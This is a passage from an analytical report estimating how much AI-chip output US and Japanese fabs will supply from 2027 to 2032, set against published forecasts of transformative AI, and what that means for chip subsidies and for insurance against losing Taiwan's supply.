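TSMC's company-wide figures suggest that a small share of its output goes to AI chips. AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025. TSMC told investors in July that smartphones still accounted for 22% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. High-performance computing accounted for 66%, but that category also includes CPUs and network chips.

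Figures for the 3-nanometre process alone suggest the opposite. Chiam and colleagues expected AI products to take 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027, and Patel's interviewer cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia would have about 70%.

Patel's account of how TSMC allocates scarce wafers suggests that Arizona will fall between these extremes. Apple used most of the 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 and is now moving to 2 nanometres, which frees wafers at the second Arizona fab but adds competition for those at the third and fourth. TSMC also prefers to give extra capacity to CPU makers, because it expects demand for CPUs to be steadier. Amazon, for example, finds it easier to get wafers for its Graviton CPU than for its Trainium accelerator. GeekRadar reports that AMD's planned 2-nanometre chips in Arizona are also server CPUs.

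The three cases below use these fractions:

- In the low case, TSMC's onshore fabs use 20% of their wafers for AI, close to accelerators' share of company revenue in 2025. The other companies' plants make no AI chips for data centers, and every unfinished plant opens a year late.
- In the middle case, TSMC's fabs use half their wafers for AI, Samsung and Rapidus use a fifth, and Intel uses none. The plants open on the dates in the table.
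- In the high case, the dates are the same, but TSMC's fabs use 80% of their wafers for AI, and Samsung and Rapidus use half. Intel wins an outside customer and uses a quarter of Fab 52 for accelerators from 2029.

All three compare onshore output with the middle path for world growth, which the table extends to 2031 at the same 40% a year.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
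| World additions | 42 GW | 59 GW | 82 GW | 115 GW | 161 GW |
| Onshore, low case | 0.9 GW (2.1%) | 0.9 GW (1.5%) | 1.5 GW (1.9%) | 2.6 GW (2.3%) | 4.2 GW (2.6%) |
| Onshore, middle case | 2.3 GW (5.5%) | 4.4 GW (7.5%) | 7.8 GW (9.5%) | 12.3 GW (10.7%) | 15.7 GW (9.7%) |
| Onshore, high case | 3.8 GW (9.0%) | 7.6 GW (12.9%) | 15.8 GW (19.2%) | 23.6 GW (20.4%) | 29.0 GW (18.0%) |

The middle share rises until 2030 because three Arizona fabs open from 2027 to 2029 and a fourth opens in 2030. It then slips because the calculation has no fab opening in 2031. A sixth Arizona fab or a Texas fab that opened early could prevent that.

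The 2027 figures for the middle and high cases are probably too high. Almost all the AI wafers that year come from the first Arizona fab, and based on the earlier estimate of Apple's orders, phone, tablet and watch chips may use well over half of that fab's output.

### Which assumption matters most

The table below changes one assumption at a time in the middle case.

| Change | Onshore share in 2030 |
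|---|---|
| No change | 10.7% |
| TSMC's onshore fabs use 20% or 80% of their wafers for AI | 5.2% or 16.1% |
| Every unfinished plant opens a year late | 6.8% |
| Arizona fabs 3, 4 and 5 each make 20,000 or 30,000 wafers per month | 9.9% or 11.4% |
| The world adds 200 gigawatts, as on the high path | 6.2% |
| The world adds 36 gigawatts, as on the low path | 34% |

Of the realistic changes, the fraction of wafers used for AI matters most. The last row has the largest calculated effect, but it isn't realistic. If the world added only 36 gigawatts in 2030, AI companies would need about 2 million 3-nanometre wafers, far fewer than TSMC is preparing to make. TSMC would then sell more Arizona wafers for phones and CPUs, and might leave the later buildings empty.

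Delays affect the 2030 share more than the exact size of the later fabs does. Bringing every unfinished plant forward by a year would raise that share more than adding 5,000 wafers per month to each of three fabs.

### A check against the world's wafers

A second method avoids the wafers-per-gigawatt figure altogether:

onshore share of AI chips = onshore share of wafers × (onshore AI fraction / world AI fraction)

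If onshore fabs use the same fraction of their wafers for AI as fabs elsewhere, their share of AI chips equals their share of wafers. The best year to test is 2028, because it is the last year for which TSMC has given a growth rate for its 2-nanometre capacity.

Estimates of TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity range from about 90,000 to 140,000 wafers per month. Tom's Hardware calculates the lower figure, for the end of 2026, from TSMC's remark that first-year capacity would be 45% higher than for its first 3-nanometre process. TrendForce summarizes a report of nearly 100,000, and TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) gives the same number. TrendForce's *Earnings Call Preview* (2026) mentions a newspaper estimate of up to 140,000.

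TSMC plans to increase its capacity for N2 and A16 by 70% a year through 2028, which would take it from 90,000 wafers per month to about 260,000 at the end of 2028. Before 2-nanometre production began, Wccftech's *TSMC 2nm production is expected to break records with capacity surpassing 3nm* reported a DigiTimes estimate of 200,000 by 2028, which now looks low.

The world also has a large stock of slightly older capacity, which Epoch AI estimated at 3.2–3.5 million wafers a year in the 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre classes for 2025. TSMC has planned for about 25% annual growth in these classes through 2027, which would bring the world total for them to about 5.2 million if its rivals kept pace. Assuming that figure holds in 2028, adding about 2.5 million wafers from the 2-nanometre fabs and about 0.6 million from Intel's and Samsung's new American fabs gives a total of roughly 8.4 million that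 year.

Onshore plants would make about 1.06 million of those wafers, or 13%, but nearly half of them would come from Intel's CPU fab. Without that fab, the onshore share is 7%, close to the 7.5% in the middle case.

Adding 59 gigawatts of AI compute would take about 3.6 million logic wafers, including the 5-nanometre ones, or 43% of the world's total. The middle case assumes that half of the wafers from TSMC's onshore fabs go to AI, which is a little above this world average. If a gigawatt needed only 24,000 wafers, AI would need only 17% of the world's wafers, and the fraction in Arizona would probably be much smaller too.

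### What a year's delay costs

If a plant with fixed output would have supplied a share s of the market on time, its share after a delay of d years is

s / g^d

where g is the yearly growth in the world's output of AI wafers, not in compute, since a late plant can still make newer designs.

At full capacity, and with half its wafers used for AI, the second Arizona fab could supply 3.3 gigawatts of AI compute a year. On the middle path, that would be 5.6% of what the world adds in 2028, 4.0% in 2029 and 2.8% in 2030. Each year of delay reduces the share by 29%, because the world's annual additions grow by 40% a year on that path and wafers per gigawatt stay constant. Growth has recently been faster. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC expected its wafer shipments for AI accelerators to rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, each year of delay would reduce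 the share by 45%.

The loss is larger if the plant's process also becomes outdated. A fab that still makes N4 wafers in 2030 may sell all of them, but its chips will do less computing per watt than 2-nanometre chips. Its share of compute would fall faster than its share of gigawatts. TSMC could avoid this by upgrading the first Arizona fab to 3 nanometres, as it is doing with some lines in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware, the upgrade can reuse 85–90% of the tools.

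### Why late plants can still supply much of the stock

Fast growth also means that most installed AI compute comes from new chips. If total compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, the older chips supply 1/2.5, or 40%, of the new total, and chips added during the year supply the other 60%. After two years at that pace, the original chips would supply only 16%. Retiring old chips would make the new ones' share even higher.

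A plant that opens late therefore misses the years when the world was adding the least compute. Suppose two identical fabs always use the newest designs, and one reaches full output at the start of 2028 and the other at the start of 2030. On the middle path, the compute each fab can supply per year grows by 40% annually as efficiency improves. By the end of 2030, the late fab has run at full output for a third as long as the early one but has supplied 45% as much compute.

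The same effect raises the onshore plants' share of installed compute. In the middle case, they would have supplied about 9% of all AI compute sold by the end of 2030, even though most of them open after 2027. Nearly three fifths of their contribution would come from chips made in 2030 alone. This assumes that onshore chips are as efficient as the average, which overstates the efficiency of chips from the first Arizona fab.

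Plants that open late lose this advantage if growth stops. If compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year and annual sales then stay flat, the share of the stock made in the latest year falls from 60% to about 38% after one flat year and 27% after two. A plant that opened in the second flat year would be adding to a large stock that other fabs had already built.

### TSMC's 30% statement

In July 2025 TSMC said that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer processes will be in Arizona once its plan there is complete. News coverage sometimes shortens this to 30% of TSMC's advanced chips, which is a much larger claim.

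The 30% refers only to TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below. It leaves out Intel, Samsung and Rapidus, and also TSMC's first two Arizona fabs, which are the only ones likely to produce much before 2029. In the second quarter of 2026, 2-nanometre chips still brought in only 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 63% for 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre chips combined.

In January 2026 Gokul Hariharan, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked when Arizona would reach 30%, or even 20%. Wei didn't name a year. He said that TSMC was speeding up in Arizona but was adding most of its new capacity in Taiwan.

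The 30% figure was a reasonable description of the 2025 plan. Four of the six Arizona fabs would use 2-nanometre or newer processes, and TSMC planned 11 more wafer fabs in Taiwan. If all 11 also used those processes and all the fabs were the same size, Arizona would have 4 of the 15 advanced fabs, or 27% of that capacity.

The plan has since grown, but the Arizona Commerce Authority, the state's economic development organization, repeated the 30% figure in July 2026, when it counted ten fabs in Arizona. Eight of those would be 2-nanometre or newer. If each made 25,000 wafers per month, together they would make 200,000, and TSMC's total would have to be about 670,000 for Arizona to have 30%. That is more than two and a half times the 260,000 expected at the end of 2028. TSMC may be planning to expand that much, or officials may have reused an old percentage.

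On the dates used above, Arizona would have capacity for about 58,000 wafers per month at 2 nanometres or newer at the end of 2030, and 75,000 a year later. Even if TSMC added no such capacity elsewhere after 2028, Arizona's share of its total would be only 18% and then 22%. TSMC does plan to add more in Taiwan, where a new site for A14 and its successors will have at least four buildings, according to Tom's Hardware. If TSMC's total capacity at these nodes grows by 40% a year after 2028, Arizona will have about 11% of it at the end of both years.

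Outside commentary is consistent with a low onshore share this decade. *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*, published by Tom's Hardware soon after TSMC's statement, noted that the company would need two more Arizona buildings to reach 30% and that Taiwan would still make most of its advanced chips. In a later survey of TSMC's plans, Tom's Hardware expected N2 and A16 production to stay mainly in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, with a smaller contribution from Arizona's third fab.

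Arizona therefore seems unlikely to reach 30% before the early 2030s, and the mid-2030s are more plausible. TSMC could reach 30% sooner by slowing its expansion in Taiwan, but that would raise Arizona's share without producing any more chips.

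## When AI might become transformative, and which plants would be running by then

Whether a fab that opens in 2030 is late depends on when AI becomes transformative. Published forecasts run from 2027 to the second half of the century, partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are predicting different events. In October 2026 the investment firm Air Street Capital predicted "AGI 2027" in its annual *State of AI Report*, without defining AGI (artificial general intelligence). Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that without a definition, it's unclear how anyone could score the prediction a year later.

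### What forecasters are dating

Most of the more careful forecasts use one of five thresholds.

- **Automated coder.** The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) sets this at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI researcher.** AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, written to accompany a 2025 scenario by the same group, defines this as an AI that does the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a practical test: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
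- **Top-expert-dominating AI.** This is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **AGI, as defined for the LEAP panel.** The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a regular survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute counts a system as AGI if it is commercially available and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labor.
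- **Economic transformation.** Here the test is what AI does to society, whatever its abilities. The institute uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

A superhuman AI researcher could greatly speed up research years before GDP changes much. Automating one company's research would also take fewer chips than automating office work across the economy.

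The table below gives the main forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reviewed the year's evidence for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

| Made in | Forecaster | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Early 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
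| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | AGI | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | AGI | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Level 9 or above on Silver's scale | 35% by 2040 |
| July 2026 | Wiblin | Fully automated AI research | Imaginable in 2027, plausible in 2028, mid-2030s still possible |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
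| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

The LEAP forecasts imply an overall median date for AGI in the late 2050s, later than the stated median of 2050, which assumes that AGI comes before 2100. The experts gave an 80% chance that it will and, if so, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though combining medians like this is rough. The question also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI arrives.

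### Why the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR reviewed internal data on performance, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

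METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

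They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

1. They extended the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing promising experiments. This gives July or September 2027.
2. They extended the growth in how much faster employees say AI makes their work, which gives mid-2028.
3. They extended Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI already automates, which gives late 2027.
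4. They ran their full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median was February 2027, or later if the futures also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

These methods rely heavily on recent data from one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Lorica reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4-fold when it includes models from other labs. By the same arithmetic, AI's part would then be about 1.3-fold. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so a result at the top of that range would hardly justify a dramatic change of forecast.

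Settling on the lower number would be a mistake, though, because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

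METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, the critical years may have started before TSMC installed any machines in its second Arizona fab.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts before. Its 2025 scenario had AI going from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. That December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now expect the harder milestone in 2027. Other forecasters made similar revisions. According to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive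 labor?* (2026), several prominent researchers moved their dates later during 2025, and every tracked forecaster who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

TSMC's second Arizona fab has slipped by about a year since 2022, while forecasts of when AI might become transformative have moved by more than a year in just twelve months.

### Why it could take much longer

Wiblin thinks short forecasts are plausible but gives four reasons why AI might still take until the mid-2030s or later.

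- Nobody knows how many different skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people. Excellent coding is clearly not enough.
- Current training methods may struggle to produce some essential abilities, such as learning from few examples or having original insights.
- Companies train AI mostly on tasks with answers that a computer can check. The gains may not carry over to messier work. An AI agent running a shop in San Francisco could manage day-to-day operations, but it gave almost no thought to strategy, and in about three months the shop's bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000.
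- Automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments. A company might replace its whole research staff with AI and find that progress only doubles.

The point about original insight has weakened since Wiblin recorded the episode in July, because AI has solved hundreds of open mathematics problems. But mathematics has unusually clear answers, so these results are weaker evidence about AI's ability to run a shop. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* page, researchers add that limits on parallel work could delay very rapid progress even after AI automates research. A million virtual researchers can't usefully divide up an experiment whose steps must happen in sequence.

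Limited chip supply is also a reason to expect transformative AI later. AI companies have been growing partly by taking chips and memory from phones, games and PCs. Wiblin expects them to run out of supply to divert around 2030, after which training compute and AI's abilities would both grow more slowly. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, likewise expected slower growth in training compute to delay AI, not counting any help from automated research. If AI isn't transformative by about 2030, new fabs will help determine when it is.

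### How past forecasts have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only company leaders were generally slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18.

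Some forecasts were wrong by a wide margin. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

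This record is a good reason to distrust the LEAP date of 2050, since Todd's comparison includes forecasts from the same panel. But most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. So the record supports earlier dates for what AI can do in a laboratory more than for economic transformation. Todd's scoring also covers a period when progress sped up, which would make almost any forecast of fast progress look good.

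AI 2027, one of the most aggressive scenarios, has been one of the most accurate. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that events were moving at about 65% of the pace it predicted, and they later raised this estimate to 75%. If the new forecast for September 2027 is too optimistic by the same amount, the ten months from November 2026 become 13, and the date moves to December 2027. If it is as far off as the least accurate of the company leaders Todd discusses, the ten months become 30, and the date moves to May 2029.

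On this evidence, a superhuman AI researcher seems more likely than not to arrive between 2027 and 2030. Economic transformation could easily come five or ten years after that.

### From a finished wafer to a running server

Fabricating a wafer takes three to four months, and by Epoch AI's figures, a finished wafer takes about six more months to become part of a running server. A new fab therefore starts to supply usable compute about nine to ten months after it opens.

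An accelerator running in September 2027 therefore probably began as a blank wafer around the end of 2026. If the AI Futures Project is right, much of the hardware for the first superhuman AI researcher is already in data centers, and the last of it is starting production about now, mostly in Taiwan.

The table adds six months to the start dates used for the capacity estimates and keeps the same 18-month ramp for plants that have yet to open. The first Arizona fab has ramped more slowly and should reach full capacity around the end of 2026.

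| TSMC plant | Volume production | First chips running | Full output reaching servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, fab 1 | Since late 2024 | Already | Mid-2027 |
| Arizona, fab 2 | October 2027 | April 2028 | October 2029 |
| Arizona, fab 3 | January 2029 | July 2029 | January 2031 |
| Kumamoto, fab 2 | January 2029 | July 2029 | January 2031 |
| Arizona, fab 4 | October 2029 | April 2030 | October 2031 |
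| Arizona, fab 5 | April 2030 | October 2030 | April 2032 |

### If AI becomes transformative in 2027 or 2028

In September 2027, TSMC's first Arizona fab would be the only onshore plant that had made a meaningful number of the accelerators in use in data centers. Intel's plants in Arizona and Ireland would be supplying server CPUs. TSMC would be starting production at its second Arizona fab and moving the first machines into its third. TSMC's second Kumamoto fab and Rapidus's plant in Hokkaido would not yet be in volume production. Any early output from Samsung's plant in Texas would go mainly to Tesla.

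The second Arizona fab adds little AI computing capacity even by the end of 2028. Chips running by then come from wafers finished by June 2028, nine months into the ramp, when the fab will have made about 68,000 wafers. If half the wafers become AI processors, they would add 0.6 gigawatts of AI chips. On the middle path for AI growth, the world would be running about 145 gigawatts of AI chips, so the fab's share would be less than half a percent.

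This is a disappointing result for a subsidy decided in 2022. TSMC had announced its first Arizona fab two years before the CHIPS Act, and the second, which the act may have encouraged, comes too late to matter much. TSMC would have had to open the second fab in October 2025 to have its full output in servers by October 2027, so even the original target of 2026 would have been too late. Japan's 2022 subsidy did get the first Kumamoto fab running quickly, but that fab makes the wrong kind of chips for AI scaling.

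If the 2027 forecasts are right, a subsidy decided today for a new fab would come too late to help. Even if the company already had its permits and started building at once, the fab would produce its first chips in October 2029. A government that takes those forecasts seriously and wants more AI chips from onshore plants would do better to work with fabs that already exist or are nearly finished. It could help TSMC keep its second Arizona fab on schedule, or encourage the company to use more of its Arizona wafers for AI processors and fewer for phones.

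### If it comes between 2029 and 2032

Several forecasts allow for this case. In early 2026, Lifland's median forecast for an automated coder was mid-2030. Wiblin reports that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. That range ends in early 2030.

Which plants would be supplying chips depends heavily on the exact year AI becomes transformative. In May 2029, the second Arizona fab would be supplying servers at about 70% of its capacity, and no chips from the third would be in use yet. A year later, chips from the third and fourth Arizona fabs and the second Kumamoto fab would be in service, and TSMC would just have opened its fifth Arizona fab. By the end of 2032, all six plants in the table would have reached full output. Rapidus might have AI chips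 in servers from 2030, and the first output from TSMC's possible Texas campus could arrive in late 2031 or 2032.

In the middle case, onshore plants would supply roughly a tenth of new AI chips in 2030, and the compute sold would roughly double every year. Losing those plants' output would delay growth in compute by about two months, or less if TSMC had built some of the same capacity in Taiwan instead. Two months is small next to the uncertainty in any forecast of AI, but it might matter to companies racing each other or to a government deciding who gets the chips.

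The 2022 subsidies look best timed for this case, because the companies have had long enough to recover from their delays. A subsidy decided today may or may not be in time. In a typical American project, the first chips would be running in December 2030 and the full output would reach servers in mid-2032. In a slow project, those dates would be December 2031 and the end of 2033. Most of the difference between fast and typical projects comes from the 14 months of permits and design, so a government would gain more by funding a project that is ready to build than by offering a larger grant to one that isn't.

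### If it comes in 2035 or later

By 2035, every plant now under construction should have been at full capacity for years, unless demand collapses or its owner abandons it. A fab approved today would also be finished, even in the slow case. Whether a plant opened in 2027 or 2028 would no longer matter much.

The LEAP experts gave AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2039, assuming it comes this century. TSMC has been introducing a full new node about every three years. If it keeps that pace, the 3-nanometre process at its second Arizona fab will be five full nodes behind the newest one by 2039. The fab would need new equipment, probably more than once, to make competitive accelerators. If AGI arrived around that time, the 2022 subsidies would have paid for a site, a trained workforce and some nearby suppliers, but the original machines would contribute little.

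Governments would also not need to hurry today. In the slow case, a new fab takes about seven years to go from approval to full output in servers, so a government could wait until 2032 to approve one that would be ready for 2039. By 2032 it would know much more about which chips AI needs.

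## Whether capacity that arrives late still matters

If the forecasts are right and AI overtakes human researchers in 2027 or 2028, most of the subsidized fabs will open afterward. They could still matter, but only if chips made after that point can change something important.

### The case that the plants come too late

If Lifland and colleagues are right, a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. The chips for such a system are already running or on order. According to Lawfare, virtually all the chips behind leading AI models come from Taiwan.

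Once AI can do AI research, it might improve quickly without many more chips. Automated researchers would look for more efficient AI software, which would let the same chips run more automated researchers. If each doubling in the number of researchers produces enough improvement to more than double the number again, progress speeds up with each round. Evidence from past research on algorithms suggests a good chance that the returns are that high, though they could be lower, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. It cites Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, who estimated in March 2025 that this process would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one year, and might compress as many as ten.

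Suppose the process starts in September 2027 and runs at the pace Davidson considers most likely. By September 2028, AI would have reached the level otherwise expected in September 2030. TSMC's second Arizona fab would have been supplying chips to servers for about five months, and its third Arizona fab would not have opened. By the time the second fab's full output reached servers, in October 2029, it might already be settled whether anyone controls the most capable AI and, if so, which company or country does.

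This argument is strong, but it depends on three claims: that the early forecast is right, that the software loop is fast, and that the important outcomes are settled during the burst of progress. If each claim had a 60% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all three being true would be only about 22%. They probably aren't independent, so the real chance could be much higher.

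### Insurance against losing Taiwan

An onshore plant that adds little in normal times could be worth far more if a war, blockade or earthquake stopped Taiwan's output. The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates that a full conflict over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10 trillion and a blockade about $2.7 trillion, according to Vision of Humanity. These figures cover all economic losses, most of which chips from Arizona could not prevent, but chips are a large part of the exposure. Patel and colleagues say eight of the world's ten largest companies depend heavily on TSMC, and more than a third of those companies' combined $2 trillion in revenue comes from hardware that needs TSMC's chips.

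Patel expects that losing Taiwan would cut the AI chip capacity added worldwide each year at the end of the decade from hundreds of gigawatts to perhaps 10 or 20, supplied by Intel and Samsung. This estimate leaves out TSMC's fabs outside Taiwan, which would be the most useful at first because an N3 design could move from Tainan to Phoenix much faster than a customer could redesign an accelerator for Intel or Samsung.

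Suppose Taiwan's output stopped at the start of 2030 and every other fab stayed at the level it had reached. On the dates used earlier, TSMC's advanced fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto would be running at about 75,000 wafers per month. If half the wafers went to AI, the fabs would supply about 8 gigawatts of chips a year. If governments or prices shifted the rest from phones and CPUs to AI, they could supply about 16. In the middle path for AI growth, the world adds 115 gigawatts in 2030, so even 16 gigawatts would replace only about a seventh of that.

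Chips already in data centers would keep working if Taiwan's supply were lost. On the same path, suppliers would have sold about 240 gigawatts of AI chips by the end of 2029. Older chips do less computing per watt, so if efficiency improves by 40% each year, all of those chips together would have about as much computing power as the 115 gigawatts planned for 2030. Losing Taiwan's supply would therefore stop the world's AI compute from doubling that year but wouldn't reduce it. With 16 gigawatts from TSMC's onshore fabs, compute would still grow by about 14%.

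Patel says that existing capacity "pales in comparison" to what companies plan to add. That is fair for a cutoff lasting several years, but it seems too gloomy for its first year. His own account of the market shows how useful old chips can be. AI companies have signed two- and three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, although the chips cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. H100s remain useful partly because better software lets them serve more text from GPT-5.4 than they could from GPT-4, a much weaker model.

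Unfinished fabs would also become more valuable, because ASML would still be making EUV tools and those meant for Taiwan would have to go elsewhere. A fab making 20,000 wafers per month needs about eight, so a year's output of 110 tools could equip nearly 14 such fabs. Buildings and engineers would then be scarcer than tools, and a half-built shell in Phoenix could save a year or more. This is one of the better arguments for starting a fab that would otherwise open too late.

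An earthquake is a different risk, because the damage might last only weeks. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC said it had recovered more than 70% of its tools within ten hours. Wafers take months to process, so new ones started in Arizona during a short stoppage wouldn't be finished in time to help. Onshore fabs would matter only after a disaster bad enough to close several Taiwanese fabs for many months.

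Whether the insurance is worth its price depends on how likely a cutoff is. Suppose a blockade has a 1% chance of happening each year and onshore fabs would avoid 5% of its cost. The expected benefit is then $1.35 billion a year, which would cover TSMC's $6.6 billion grant in about five years. But the tax credit on a single $20 billion fab can be worth $7 billion, so subsidizing several fabs would cost far more than that grant. At a 3% chance and 10% of the loss avoided, the benefit rises to about $8 billion a year and the subsidy looks cheap. These percentages are illustrative. American taxpayers would also pay for the whole subsidy, while the benefits would be spread across the world.

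Some of the benefit might come without a war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that China could blockade Taiwan or seize outlying islands, then use Taiwan's chip production as leverage to demand concessions. A country that made some of its own chips could refuse such demands more easily. But many people in Taiwan see the world's need for its chips as a "silicon shield" against attack, and may worry that fabs abroad weaken it. With only about a tenth of new AI chips coming from onshore plants in 2030, the rest of the world would still have plenty of reason to protect Taiwan.

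### How long Arizona could run without Taiwan

The best objection to the insurance argument is that a fab in Arizona may stop working if Taiwan's chip industry shuts down. The fab relies on Taiwan for engineers, parts, packaging and new processes, and it could do without some of these for much longer than others.

Staffing would be the most immediate problem at a new fab. About 87% of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan, according to Patel and colleagues. In ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, an interview from an earlier stage of the project, Eric Breckenfeld stresses that Taiwanese engineers come to Arizona to run the fabs. ASML also keeps teams beside TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, so some of the know-how there belongs to toolmakers. Without these engineers, a country might build a fab in three years and still not bring it to full capacity.

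A fab that already runs well needs less help. The first Phoenix fab has a trained workforce, and its Taiwanese staff would presumably stay after a cutoff. It could probably keep making N4 wafers for some time, though yields would fall whenever a difficult fault appeared. The third fab would be in far more trouble if the cutoff came in 2028, when engineers should be installing and qualifying its tools.

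Patel considered a plan to fly TSMC's process engineers out of Taiwan in a crisis. The engineers would bring most of the know-how, but replacing the fabs they left behind would still take many years. Flying out the EUV tools would be impractical, since each one fills several planes.

Materials and spare parts could run out sooner than skills. Many of TSMC's suppliers outside Arizona are in Japan and other parts of Asia and could keep shipping if the sea routes stayed open. But Patel notes that chipmaking machines contain many chips made in Taiwan. Most of those chips are not advanced, so another company could eventually make substitutes, but a machine that needed a new control board could not run until one arrived. How long the Arizona fab could keep running depends on its stocks, which chipmakers rarely disclose. A reasonable guess is that it could run normally for weeks or a few months,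 and then at whatever rate its non-Taiwanese suppliers could support.

Packaging is the clearest weakness today. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, every Blackwell die made in Arizona still went to Taiwan for packaging. Domino Theory's *Advanced Packaging Is the Latest AI Bottleneck* attributes slow US progress to technical complexity and cultural differences. TechSpot reports that the American buildout is beginning to change how much a Taiwan crisis would damage US industry in its first months. For AI accelerators, the change must still be small. If Taiwan were cut off tomorrow, chips made in Phoenix would depend on packaging plants in countries such as South Korea.

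Arizona should be in a better position by 2030. Amkor's first packaging plant there is due to start production in 2028. In September 2026 Amkor announced a second phase that would nearly triple the campus's cleanroom space, from 33,000 to about 93,000 square metres, because customers had already committed to more than the first phase could handle. It expects to finish building that phase by the end of 2029, so most of its output would come later. But SK Hynix has delayed the start of its high-bandwidth memory packaging plant in Indiana from the second half of 2028 to the second half of 2029, according to Voltgrid News' *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (2026).

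The loss of process development would take the longest to hurt. TSMC has given no year for A14 in Phoenix, according to GeekRadar, and a cutoff before A14 is transferred would leave Arizona on N2 or older processes. That would matter little in the first year, because designers could keep improving chips for those processes. After several years, chips would improve much more slowly unless Intel, Samsung or a rebuilt TSMC research team could take over developing new processes.

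The subsidized factories offer poor protection against supply disruptions in 2027 and fairly good protection by 2030, if the packaging plants open on time. A government that wants protection sooner might get more from stockpiling materials and spare parts in Arizona than from paying for a sixth fab, and it could build the stockpile within months.

### Chip demand after AI becomes transformative

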